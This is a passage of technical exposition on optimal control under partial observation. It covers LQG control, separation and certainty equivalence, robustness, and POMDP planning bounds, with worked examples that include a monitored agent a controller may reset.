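The system is the one from the Kalman filter, z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bu(t) + noise with covariance W, and each step costs zᵀMz + uᵀRu. The matrices M and R set the price of errors and of effort. A controller that could see z should choose u = −Lz, where

L = (R + BᵀSB)⁻¹BᵀSA

and S solves the *Riccati equation*

S = M + Aᵀ[S − SB(R + BᵀSB)⁻¹BᵀS]A

*Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) gives the version for a finite run, in which S and L depend on the time remaining. Far from the end of the run, S and L converge to the values above.

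For the gap in the tracking example, A, B, M, R and W all equal 1. The Riccati equation reduces to S² = S + 1, so S = 1.618 and L = S/(1 + S) = 0.618. The controller should push back by 62% of the gap.

Completing the square shows why this is optimal. If the gap is e and the push is u, the expected square of the next gap is (e + u)² + 1. Multiplying this by S and adding the cost of the present step gives

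e² + u² + S(e + u)² + S = Se² + (1 + S)(u + Le)² + S

When we add these equations over a long run, S times the squared gap appears on the left for one step and on the right for the next, so all but the first and last of these terms cancel. What remains is

average cost = S + (1 + S) × average of (u + Le)²

No controller can avoid the first term, which comes from the disturbances. If the controller sees the gap, it can make the second term zero by choosing u = −Le, which leaves an average cost of 1.618 per step.

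If the gap is hidden, let m be the filter's estimate and P the variance of its error. Given the observations, the error has mean zero, so

average of (u + Le)² = average of (u + Lm)² + L²P

The controller makes the first part zero by choosing u = −Lm. It cannot change the second part, because its actions do not affect P. An engineer can therefore design the best filter without knowing the costs and the best gain L without knowing the noise. This result is called the *separation principle*.

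The filter has its own Riccati equation for the variance P⁻ before each measurement, (P⁻)² = P⁻ + 1. The solution is again 1.618, so the filter gain and P are both 0.618. Measuring the gap with noise adds (1 + S)L²P to the cost. Since (1 + S)L² = 1, the increase is 0.618, for a total of 2.236.

The two equations agree because all the constants are 1, but P⁻ is computed forwards in time and S backwards. If the controller knows the initial gap, P⁻ rises from 1 towards 1.618 over the first steps of the run. S takes the same values in the same order, counting back from the last step of a finite run.

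The policy takes two lines of arithmetic per step. If the estimated gap is 2, the controller pushes by −1.236, which gives a predicted gap of 0.764. If the next measurement is 1.5, which is 0.736 above the prediction, the controller raises its estimate by 0.618 × 0.736 to 1.219 and pushes by −0.753.

### What drift adds to the cost

If the target stood still, the disturbance in the gap would have variance 0.5 instead of 1. S and L would not change, since the Riccati equation for S does not contain W. The unavoidable term would fall to 1.618 × 0.5 = 0.809. P⁻ would satisfy (P⁻)² = 0.5P⁻ + 0.5, which gives P⁻ = 1, so the gain and the error variance would both be 0.5. The average cost would be 0.809 + 0.5 = 1.309.

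Drift therefore adds 0.927 to the cost per step, even for a controller that handles it perfectly. Tracking the target accounts for 0.809 of this, and the less precise estimate accounts for the other 0.118.

A controller with the wrong drift model has a higher average cost. The formula for this cost holds for any policy that keeps the gap from growing without limit, so a controller that uses L = 0.618 with a badly tuned filter has an average cost of 1.618 plus the true mean squared error of its estimate. The true disturbance variance is 1 throughout the table.

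| Disturbance variance the controller assumes | Filter gain | True mean squared error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing moves) | falls towards 0 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 4.57 | 6.19 |
| 0.5 (the target never moves) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.28 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.618 | 0.62 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.98 | 2.60 |

In the first row, the controller is designed as if only its own pushes change the gap. Apart from those pushes, the gap would then be constant, and the best estimate of a constant is the average of all the measurements. With no prior information about the gap, the gain at measurement t is therefore 1/t. The hundredth measurement moves the estimate by only 1% of the forecast error, so the estimate stops following the target. The mean squared error grows by about 1/3 per step and reaches about 33 after 100 steps. The controller also almost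 stops pushing because, by its estimate, its earlier pushes have closed the gap.

A controller that ignores only the target's drift does much better. Its predicted average cost is 1.309 and its actual average cost is 2.28, which is only 2% above the minimum because the allowance for the agent's own disturbances keeps the gain at 0.5. Assuming too much movement adds at most 0.38 to the cost per step, since in the extreme case the filter uses only the latest measurement, whereas the cost added by assuming too little movement has no upper limit.

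The filter's advantage over simpler rules is small in this example. A memoryless controller that multiplies the latest measurement by −0.41 has an average cost of 2.26.

### When separation holds

The derivation depends on the claim that pushes don't affect the error variance. In discrete time, this is easy to check because the controller knows its past pushes and can subtract their effect from every measurement. This leaves the measurements it would have received if it had never pushed, so every policy gives it the same information about the disturbances.

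In continuous time, the controller changes a signal at the same moment it reacts to it, so the argument for the separation principle can become circular. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, report that early authors often assumed the principle without proof. A nonlinear policy makes the measurements non-Gaussian, and a proof must rule out that such a policy extracts extra information from them. Any fixed delay between measurement and action, however short, removes the difficulty.

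Wonham's *On the Separation Theorem of Stochastic Control* (1968) considered only policies in which the action is a function of time and the current estimate. The function had to be Lipschitz, which means that a change in the estimate changes the action by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The theorem also covers some costs that are not quadratic, but it requires as many measured signals as state variables, which Georgiou and Lindquist consider a serious restriction. The tracking agent's gap would meet this requirement, but an agent with a measured position and a hidden target would not.

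Georgiou and Lindquist instead require a feedback loop to be *deterministically well-posed*. For every possible path of the noise, the equations must have exactly one solution, and that solution must not depend on the future. They prove that the Kalman filter combined with the gain L is the unique optimum among all policies that meet this condition, including nonlinear and discontinuous ones. The condition excludes, for example, a push equal to |x|^(2/3) near x = 0, because without noise, a system that starts at zero under this push could stay there or leave at any moment. However, the condition is often hard to verify for a given policy.

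### Separation and certainty equivalence

Separation means that the best action depends on the observations only through the state estimate. *Certainty equivalence* is a stronger property. It means that the rule that would be best if the controller saw the state and nothing were random is still best when applied to the estimate. LQG control has both properties.

A certainty-equivalent controller can be suboptimal when the cost is asymmetric. Suppose that on the last step pushing has no cost, no disturbance follows, and the remaining gap costs 3 per unit if it is positive and 1 per unit if it is negative. A certainty-equivalent controller would push by −m. The best controller pushes by −(m + 0.67√P), about 0.53 further in the negative direction, which leaves only a 25% probability of a positive gap. The filter's design does not change, but the action now includes a margin that grows with the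 uncertainty.

*The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (van de Water and Willems, 1981) shows that when certainty equivalence is defined as replacing every random quantity by its mean, as many authors defined it, the result depends on how one writes the equations. In the paper's example, the state is multiplied by a random factor a before the controller adds a push u. Suppose the state is 1, a is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the controller wants the next state, a + u, to be close to zero. The mean of a is 2, so the definition gives a push of −2. But if we write a as c², where c is 0 or 2, the mean of c is 1, so the definition gives a push of −1 for the same system.

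Van de Water and Willems avoid this by averaging actions. For each possible outcome of the random quantities, they find the action that would be best if that outcome were known, then take the mean of these actions given the observations. In the example, the actions are 0 and −4, so the push is −2 however one writes the equation. They prove that LQG control is certainty equivalent under this definition.

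### Doyle's counterexample

LQG control is optimal if the model is right. When the controller has access to the whole state, the optimal policy for a continuous-time system also tolerates considerable errors in the model. For example, the system remains stable even if the control input has twice the expected effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG control guarantees no such margin when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

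Doyle proved this with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The controller measures x₁ with noise of intensity 1. The same disturbance w, with intensity σ, affects both variables. The running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal policy sets u to −f times the estimate of x₁ + x₂, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the forecast error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

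Now suppose that the real push is ρ times the intended one, while the filter still assumes that ρ = 1. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − ρ)fd > 0 and f + d − 4 + 2(ρ − 1)fd > 0

With q = σ = 1, the first condition fails once the push is 5.6% too strong. With q = σ = 10,000, it fails once the push is 0.01% too strong, and the second condition fails if the push is 1% too weak. Beyond these limits, the state grows without bound. A controller that measured both variables would keep this system stable for any ρ above ½.

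The cause is the same subtraction that makes separation work. The filter subtracts the effect of the intended push, so when the real push differs, the remainder (ρ − 1)u enters the estimation error. The large gains f and d then feed that error back into the next push. Doyle points out that engineers had often raised q or σ hoping to make a design less sensitive, although in this example doing so reduces the margins.

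Other LQG designs can be very tolerant. The tracking agent stays stable until its pushes are six times as strong as the controller intends. If the controller saw the gap directly, the limit would be 3.2 times, so the filter makes this agent more tolerant. Doyle concludes that engineers have to test the margins of each design, and suggests that adding fictitious noise when designing the filter might improve them.

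### Paying for robustness

One response to model error is to penalise large costs more heavily. *Risk-sensitive control*, which Jacobson introduced in 1973, minimises

(2/β) log E[exp(β/2 × total cost)]

For small β, this is approximately the mean of the total cost plus β/4 times its variance, and it approaches the LQG objective as β goes to zero. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021) describes how the solution differs from the LQG solution when the controller observes the state. In the notation used here, (S⁻¹ − βW)⁻¹ replaces S in the bracket of the Riccati equation and in the formula for L. The gain therefore depends on the size of the disturbances, unlike in LQG control.

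For the tracking agent with a visible gap, the new equation is S² − S = 1/(1 − β), with L = S − 1. The table compares three values of β, first for independent random disturbances of variance 1 and then for a gap that shifts by 1 in the same direction at every step.

| β | Gain L | Average cost, random disturbances | Cost per step, steady shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LQG) | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
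| 0.2 | 0.725 | 1.65 | 2.90 |
| 0.5 (upper limit) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Modest risk aversion adds little to the controller's loss here. With β = 0.2, the loss is 2% higher if the target wanders randomly, as the model assumes, and 20% lower if it moves steadily. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) notes that β has an upper limit. For the tracking agent the limit is 0.5, and above it the expected exponential becomes infinite in a long enough run, whatever the policy.

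At the limit, risk-sensitive control becomes *H∞ control*, which ignores probabilities and minimises the largest ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance. In this example, the H∞ controller cancels the whole gap at every step, and the ratio is 2 for every sequence of disturbances. For the LQG controller, the largest ratio is 3.62. Below the limit, the risk-sensitive controller still guarantees a ratio of at most 1/β. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) describes risk-sensitive control as LQG-like control with an implicit H∞ constraint.

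Such a bound also covers Doyle's kind of error, because a push of the wrong strength acts as an extra disturbance (ρ − 1)u. If the total cost is at most twice the total squared disturbance, this extra disturbance cannot sustain itself as long as 2(ρ − 1)² is below 1. The system is therefore stable if the push differs from its intended strength by less than about 71%. In this example, the H∞ controller handles a steady drift better than the LQG controller with a visible gap, but it fails when pushes are twice the intended strength, while the LQG controller tolerates pushes up to 3.2 times the intended strength.

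Risk-sensitive control also limits the expected cost when the disturbances don't follow the assumed distribution. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* gives such a bound for quantum systems, and the same inequality holds for ordinary probabilities. With β = 0.2 and a visible gap, the tracking agent's average cost is at most 2.1 plus ten times the Kullback-Leibler divergence per step between the true and assumed disturbances. Adding a steady shift of 1 to the usual noise makes the divergence 0.5 and the bound 7.1. The actual cost is 4.6, compared with 5.2 for the LQG controller.

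The method is unsuitable for heavy-tailed disturbances because they make the expectation of the exponential infinite. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) instead limits risk. When the state is visible, its method needs only a finite fourth moment for the disturbances. With partial observation, all higher moments must be finite, but the best action is still a linear function of the state estimate plus a constant.

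*Distributionally robust* control minimises the worst expected cost over a set of possible noise distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2023), the set contains all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a Gaussian model. This distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) treats the problem as a game against an adversary who picks the noise distribution. Under mild assumptions, a linear policy is optimal and the worst noise is Gaussian, so the controller keeps much of the simplicity of LQG control.

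The 2023 paper's set contains only noises independent of one another, which excludes a target that tends to keep moving in the same direction. Both papers take the system matrices as given, so neither addresses Doyle's error in the strength of the push. More demanding criteria need more computation. Hajar, Kargin and Hassibi (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability*, minimise the worst expected regret against a controller that knows all future disturbances, and their optimisation problem grows with the length of the run.

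### Changes that break separation

Georgiou and Lindquist show that the gain stays the same under non-Gaussian noise, even with jumps, if the disturbances are unpredictable from the past. But the controller must use the exact conditional mean, which the Kalman filter no longer provides. If the tracking target made rare jumps that were equally likely in either direction, the controller could keep L = 0.618 and approximate the mean with a particle filter. The theorem also assumes that the resulting loop is well-posed. Georgiou and Lindquist could not prove that the policy meets this condition in their example, where a disturbance jumps once by +1 or −1 at a random time.

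Separation can also hold when the system itself changes, if the controller observes the changes. Guo and Wang (2025) prove this in *A Separation Principle for Conditional Mean-Field Type Linear Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* for a system that switches randomly between regimes, when the controller knows the current regime but only partly observes the state.

Unknown parameters are a more serious problem, because the controller's actions then affect what it learns. In Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, the controller applies a push u and observes θu plus noise, where θ is an unknown constant. The push reduces the variance of θ from P to P/(1 + Pu²). If the variance starts at 1, a push of 0 leaves it at 1, while a push of 3 reduces it to 0.1. The push that minimises the immediate cost may therefore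 not be the best one, and dual control studies this trade-off.

Certainty equivalence can be optimal even when actions affect the precision of the estimates. Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in 1974 that this was impossible for linear systems with quadratic costs, but Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof and constructed a counterexample. In it, a sensor reports only whether the state is positive or negative, which is most informative when the two answers are equally likely. The estimate is already zero, so any push would make the sensor less informative, and the certainty-equivalent push is also zero.

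They can also conflict directly. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems in which the push changes the strength of the measured signal, and the controller receives each measurement only after choosing the push. It shows that the LQG push can be worse than every other push near it.

For example, suppose that x moves like the gap in the tracking example for two steps, with the usual costs and a final cost of x². The controller's initial estimate is 1, with variance 1. Its first measurement is (0.6 + u)x plus an error of variance 0.1. The LQG push is −0.6, which cancels the signal. Pushes of about −0.4 and −0.8 each reduce the expected total cost by 0.04. The loss is small in this case, but Sattar and colleagues also describe systems in which the sensor works only while the controller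 pushes. If the initial estimate is zero, the LQG controller never pushes, so it never receives a signal that would make it start.

Separation also assumes a single controller that remembers everything it has seen. Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, but its two decisions are based on different information, and the best policy is nonlinear.

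The two-mode agent falls outside LQG control for several of these reasons. Its state is one of two modes, the size of a reset cannot be adjusted, and a reset leaves the controller certain that the agent is on-goal. Because each reset changes both the agent and the precision of the estimate, the controller has to plan over beliefs.

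## Choosing actions by planning over beliefs

Outside LQG control, the best action usually depends on more than the state estimate. The controller has to compare actions by all the costs that may follow, which depend on its whole belief. Dynamic programming does this by working backwards from the last step.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

Let Vₙ(b) be the lowest expected cost over n remaining steps when the controller's belief is b. With no steps left, V₀(b) = 0. With more steps left, the *Bellman equation* gives

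Vₙ(b) = minₐ { c(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) Vₙ₋₁(bᵃᵒ) }

Here c(b, a) is the average cost of action a under the belief b, P(o | b, a) is the probability that the next observation is o, and bᵃᵒ is the belief that the filter produces after action a and observation o. Over a finite horizon, γ can be 1. If the objective is hidden too, b is a distribution over pairs (x, θ) and the equation stays the same.

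Because b varies continuously, nobody can list Vₙ(b) for every belief. Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 algorithm avoids this by using the fact that Vₙ is always the minimum of finitely many linear functions of b. With one step left, the expected cost c(b, a) of each action is linear in b. Suppose now that Vₙ₋₁(b) is the smallest of several sums of the form Σₛ α(s)b(s). Bayes' rule divides by P(o | b, a) and the Bellman equation multiplies by it, so the two cancel:

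P(o | b, a) Vₙ₋₁(bᵃᵒ) = min over α of Σₛ′ α(s′) O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The right-hand side is again a minimum of linear functions of b, because adding such minima over the observations and then minimizing over the actions preserves this form. This form therefore holds for any finite number of steps.

Each linear function α corresponds to a plan that specifies the current action and a response to every later observation, and α(s) is the cost of that plan if the true state is s. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so its average over several beliefs is at most its value at the average belief. A free observation therefore cannot raise the expected cost if the model is right.

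With no end date and γ below 1, value iteration approaches a limit that is still concave but may have infinitely many linear pieces. When states are continuous, an optimal policy may not exist. Kara and Yüksel review conditions under which one exists for discounted costs: the cost is continuous and bounded, the action set is compact, and a small change in the belief produces only a small change in the distribution of the next belief. The average cost per step is harder to analyse, and one of the existence results for it may hold only for some starting beliefs.

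### When to reset the two-mode agent

Let p be the controller's probability that the two-mode agent is off-goal, given whether the monitor has raised an alarm. Future costs are not discounted here, so γ = 1.

With one step left, running has an expected cost of p and resetting has a cost of 0.5. The controller should reset if p exceeds 0.5, so V₁(p) = min(p, 0.5).

With two steps left, resetting now adds 0.5 to the total. The agent then slips with probability 0.02 before the last step. An alarm would raise the off-goal probability to only 0.109, which is below 0.5, so the controller would let the agent run whether or not the monitor raised one. The total is therefore 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52.

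If the controller lets the agent run instead, it pays p now. The off-goal probability before the next observation is q = 0.02 + 0.98p. For q between 1/7 and about 0.69, the best response on the last step is to reset after an alarm and run after silence. An alarm has probability 0.1 + 0.5q, and an off-goal agent with a silent monitor has probability 0.4q, so the last step costs

0.5(0.1 + 0.5q) + 0.4q = 0.05 + 0.65q

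Substituting for q gives a total of 0.063 + 1.637p. This equals 0.52 when p = 0.457/1.637 = 0.279, which is the new threshold.

The controller has two choices now and two after each of the two possible observations, which makes eight possible two-step plans, but only three of them are ever best.

| Plan | Total cost if on-goal now | Total cost if off-goal now | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, then run | 0.02 | 2 | below 0.125 |
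| Run, then reset after an alarm | 0.063 | 1.7 | between 0.125 and 0.279 |
| Reset, then run | 0.52 | 0.52 | above 0.279 |

Now suppose someone switches the monitor off before the last step. Resetting still gives a total loss of 0.52. Running gives a loss of p now and q later, a total of 0.02 + 1.98p. The two totals are equal at the threshold, p = 0.5/1.98 = 0.2525.

With a working monitor, the controller therefore lets the agent run in some cases where it would otherwise reset it. At p = 0.26, for example, q is 0.275. Without the monitor, running has an expected cost of 0.26 + 0.275 = 0.535, so a reset is better. With the monitor, an alarm would raise the off-goal probability to 0.69 and the controller would reset the agent, while silence would lower it to 0.14 and the controller would let the agent run. Responding to the monitor in this way reduces the expected cost of the last step from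 0.275 to 0.229 and the total to 0.489, so running is better. The monitor doesn't improve the plan that begins with a reset, because information has value only if it can change an action, and under that plan the controller would run the agent on the last step whether or not there was an alarm.

The threshold falls further as the run gets longer, because a reset also prevents off-goal penalties on later steps. It is 0.232 with three steps left. In an endless run judged by average cost, it is about 0.22 with the monitor and 0.127 without it.

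The figure of 0.127 comes from comparing reset schedules. Without a monitor, the best schedule is to reset every seventh step. Each seven-step cycle then costs 0.5 for the reset and 0.39 in expected off-goal charges, an average of 0.127 per step. Postponing a reset by one step costs p but delays the rest of the schedule by a step, which saves the average cost of 0.127. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when p is below 0.127.

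With the monitor, the simple rule of resetting when an alarm follows another within four steps is very close to optimal. Its average cost is 0.060, compared with 0.071 for resetting at every alarm and only 0.010 for a controller that could observe the mode.

### How hard exact planning is

The number of possible plans grows extremely fast as plans get longer. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 plans for two steps, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. An exact algorithm can discard most of them, as in the table above, but it may still have to keep a very large number.

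Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Deciding whether some policy for a finite-horizon POMDP keeps the expected cost at or below a given bound is PSPACE-complete, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, which includes all of NP. The same question takes polynomial time if the controller observes the state, and is NP-complete if it observes nothing. They also showed that even unlimited advance computation is unlikely to help in general, because a controller with limited time and memory at each step still could not carry out an optimal policy.

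With an infinite horizon, the question of whether any policy does better than a given threshold becomes *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* for total reward with and without discounting, average reward, and the probability of reaching a goal or avoiding a bad state. Even approximating the best achievable probability of reaching a goal is impossible in general, because no algorithm can always distinguish a probability close to 1 from one close to 0.

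Discounted problems differ in this respect because costs in the distant future add little to the total. If costs lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after T steps changes the total by at most γᵀ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, a horizon of 66 steps brings this below 0.01. A planner can therefore compute the optimal value to any accuracy, given enough time. The exact threshold question stays undecidable because the optimum may equal the threshold, in which case no approximation, however close, can determine the answer.

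These theorems concern the worst case over all POMDPs. They rule out a general planner that is both efficient and always optimal, unless all PSPACE problems can be solved efficiently, so an efficient planner with a guarantee must assume something about the problem or accept some loss of optimality. The theorems still allow exact solutions to particular problems, as the two-mode agent shows, and fast algorithms for classes of problems with helpful structure.

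### Sampling beliefs and searching trees

*Point-based* planners apply the Bellman equation only at a chosen set of beliefs, and keep one linear function for each. Because a linear function found at one belief also gives a valid cost at every other, the result covers the whole space. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Point-Based Value Iteration*, bound the error in the computed values by

(c_max − c_min) d / (1 − γ)²

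where d is the largest distance from any belief the controller could reach to the nearest chosen one, summing the absolute differences in probability over the states. The model must be known and finite.

For the two-mode agent with γ = 0.9, a set of 21 evenly spaced beliefs gives d = 0.05 and a bound of 5. That bound is uninformative because a controller that resets at every step already has a total cost of 5. With 201 beliefs, the bound is 0.5. Even spacing is practical on a line segment, but the number of points needed for a given d grows exponentially with the number of states. Planners of this kind therefore concentrate on beliefs that the controller is likely to reach.

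Rounding the belief to the nearest point of a grid gives another finite problem. Kara and Yüksel bound the resulting policy's loss by

2K₁L / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γK₂))

Here L is the width of the largest grid cell, K₁ limits how fast the cost changes with the state, and K₂ limits how much the distribution of the next belief can change when the present belief does. The bound requires γK₂ to be below 1. Their formula gives K₂ = 1.96 for the two-mode agent, so the bound applies only if γ is below 0.51. For larger γ, a weaker result still shows that the loss goes to zero as the cells shrink, but gives no rate.

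*Tree-search* planners calculate only what the present decision requires. Starting from the current belief, they build a tree of possible actions and observations, choose an action, and start again after the next observation. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, do this by simulation. Each simulated run starts from a state drawn at random from the belief. At each node that the tree already contains, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

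average reward so far + k √(log N / n)

where N counts the visits to the node, n counts how often the planner has tried the action there, and k is a constant. The second term leads the planner to retry actions it has rarely tried. The method needs only a simulator, and its estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows. This is an asymptotic guarantee, so it gives no limit on the error after, say, 10,000 simulations. Other tree-search planners have error bounds for a finite number of simulations, but these hold only with high probability.

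Barenboim and Indelman, in *Online POMDP planning with anytime deterministic optimality guarantees*, obtain bounds that hold with certainty at any moment of the search. Their planner examines only some of the possible observations and states. If it leaves out only observations, the error in the value of a policy is at most

R_max × Σ (1 − mₖ)

where the sum runs over the future steps, R_max is the largest possible reward or cost in absolute value, and mₖ is the probability that the first k future observations are all in the part of the tree that the planner has kept. The bound counts every neglected future as if it were as bad, or as good, as possible.

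Suppose the two-mode agent is certainly on-goal, and a planner looks two steps ahead but follows only the branches in which the monitor stays silent and the agent runs. The monitor stays silent on the first step with probability 0.89 and on both steps with probability 0.79. With R_max = 1, the error is at most (1 − 0.89) + (1 − 0.79) = 0.32. Adding the missing branches reduces this bound to zero.

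A similar calculation gives upper and lower bounds on the optimal value when the planner also leaves out some states. The planner can then permanently discard an action if its upper bound is below another action's lower bound. Barenboim and Indelman report that their bounds add little computation to existing algorithms of a suitable form, and that using them to choose actions can improve performance. Unlike a simulation-based planner, theirs needs explicit transition, observation and starting probabilities. It also requires discrete states, actions and observations. The bounds are guaranteed only for the probabilities the planner is given, so an error in the drift model invalidates the guarantee.

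### Remembering only recent observations

A controller can also avoid planning over the space of beliefs by acting on a window of the last N observations and actions. To choose an action, it substitutes a fixed distribution for its belief N steps ago and updates that distribution with the contents of the window. This works well if the filter is stable.

Kara and Yüksel turn this into a bound. The expected loss of the best window policy, after the first N steps have filled the window, is at most

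4 c_max αᴺ / (1 − γ)², with α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_Q)

where costs lie between 0 and c_max. The number δ_T is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from two different states under the same action, and δ_Q is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of two states. An overlap of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they have no outcome in common. If α = 0.5, c_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.39 for a window of ten steps and halves with every further step.

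The bound is useful only if α is below 1. When the two-mode agent runs, an on-goal agent stays on-goal with probability 0.98 and an off-goal agent never returns, so the transition distributions from the two modes overlap by only 0.02. The monitor's observations in the two modes overlap by 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. This gives α = 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.47, and the bound grows with the length of the window. A better monitor would make the bound even worse, because the formula relies on random movement to erase the past and counts informative observations as a possible source of disagreement.

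Under an alternative condition in the same review, every observation must be possible in every state, and the probability of moving to any given state can differ by at most a bounded factor between starting states. The two-mode agent fails this condition too, because an off-goal agent cannot return to its goal by running another step. If it recovered by itself with probability 0.08 per step, the condition would hold, but each extra remembered step would reduce the bound by only about 0.4%.

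Even so, the rule that resets when two alarms come within four steps of each other needs only a short window, and its average cost is almost optimal. When these bounds fail, they don't determine how well a window policy performs.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assume instead that the observations are informative. For some ω above 0, any two beliefs whose probabilities differ by a total of D must lead to observation probabilities that differ by at least ωD. The way the state moves can be arbitrary. For a problem with S states and H steps, their algorithm then finds a policy within ε of the optimum in a time that grows roughly as

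(number of actions × number of observations) to the power C log(SH/ε)/ω⁴

for some constant C. Such a running time is *quasi-polynomial*, slower than any polynomial but much faster than an exponential. The policy again uses a window of recent observations, whose length is proportional to the exponent. They also show that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no algorithm can do much better for this class of problems.

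The two-mode agent meets this condition with ω = 0.5, so the theorem covers a case that the previous bounds miss, but it is of little practical use there. For 100 steps and ε = 1, the exponent is about 85 even if C is only 1, and a window of that length has about 10⁵¹ possible contents.

The condition is also hard to meet when an objective drifts. If θ never affects the observations, two beliefs that differ only about θ lead to the same observation probabilities, so ω is 0. ω is also 0 whenever there are fewer possible observations than hidden states. For example, a monitor with two signals cannot meet the condition for an agent with ten values of x and five of θ, even if observations over many steps would eventually reveal both.

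### Compressing the history

A window is only one way to summarise the past. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems*, ask what any summary must do to support good decisions. An *approximate information state* is a summary of the history that predicts the expected cost of each action to within ε and the distribution of its own next value to within δ. If a controller plans as though the summary were the true state, its loss is at most

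2(ε + γρδ)/(1 − γ)

where ρ measures how strongly the planned values depend on the summary. The exact belief has ε = δ = 0. The conditions do not refer to hidden states, so they also suit a summary that a neural network has learned from data. However, the errors must be small for every possible history, which is hard to verify by testing.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah et al., 2022) gives a related bound for a standard learning algorithm that treats such a summary as the state. The algorithm still converges under the paper's assumptions, which include statistics that don't change over time. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the distribution of the next observation given the summary is within total variation distance ε of the distribution given the full history. The learned values then differ from those of the best policy based on the full history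 by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1, while the largest possible total discounted reward is 10.

Chandak and colleagues let the reward depend only on the summary, the action and the next observation, so a summary that predicts observations well also predicts rewards well. This assumption excludes objectives that drift without affecting the observations. Handling that case requires the separate condition on expected cost in the definition by Subramanian and colleagues.

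### When the belief is wrong

The Bellman equation assumes that the controller computes its belief correctly. McDonald and Yüksel (2022), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability*, study a controller that has the right model but starts from a wrong belief and plans accordingly. They split its loss at any step n into three parts:

- the extra cost it incurs before step n
- the later cost of having steered the system into a worse position by then
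- the later cost of acting on a belief that is still wrong

Filter stability reduces the last part. If the lowest achievable cost is also the same from every starting belief, the loss is zero. This is true of the two-mode agent's average cost, because a single reset brings the agent to the same condition from any start, and the cost of that reset disappears in the average. The argument requires the controller's starting belief to give nonzero probability to everything that is possible.

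A language-model agent may go on making errors in its belief throughout a run. Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*, treats this as a separate source of loss. An agent can choose from M tools, of which only k matter for its tasks, and learns from T steps of data which ones to use. The language model turns the conversation into an approximate belief. Let ε_b be the largest difference between this and the correct belief at any step, summed over all states. The theorem limits the agent's total loss to

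C₁ k √(log M / T) + C₂ ε_b + ε_approx

The first term is the cost of learning from limited data. It grows slowly with the number of tools, so that going from 1,000 tools to 1,000,000 increases it by only 41%. The last term covers the use of a simplified training objective. The middle term is the cost of a wrong belief, with

C₂ = L_r/(1 − γ) + γ R_max L_P/(1 − γ)²

where L_r and L_P limit how fast the expected reward and the distribution of the next belief can change with the present belief. If L_r, L_P and R_max are all 1 and γ = 0.9, C₂ is 100, and a belief error of 0.01 allows a loss of 1. More data reduces the first term but does nothing to the second, so a better learning procedure cannot make up for a language model that misreads the situation.

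Separating the two kinds of error is useful, but the condition behind L_P is stronger than it looks. Suppose the two-mode agent starts from an off-goal probability of 0.10. The next belief is then 0.445 after an alarm or 0.056 after silence. From 0.11, it is 0.468 or 0.061. The two pairs share no value, so under the theorem's measure the distributions of the next belief are the maximum distance apart, even though the starting beliefs are nearly the same. The same happens with starting beliefs that are even closer, so no finite L_P exists. Kara and Yüksel avoid this problem by using the Wasserstein distance, which is small when the possible next beliefs are close. A similar change might repair Majumdar's theorem, but it would alter the constants.

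The definition of ε_b is also strict because it uses the worst step in the run. Wang and colleagues observed belief inertia, in which a model keeps to a wrong answer despite the evidence. A single step of this can bring ε_b close to its maximum of 2, which makes the bound almost uninformative, however accurate the agent is at other times.

Belief errors can also disrupt how the agent learns which tools matter. Majumdar shows that the agent identifies these tools correctly if the belief error ε_b is below a limit proportional to √(log M / T). This limit shrinks as data accumulate, so with 100 times as much data, the permitted error is a tenth as large.

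### Limits on the probability of harm

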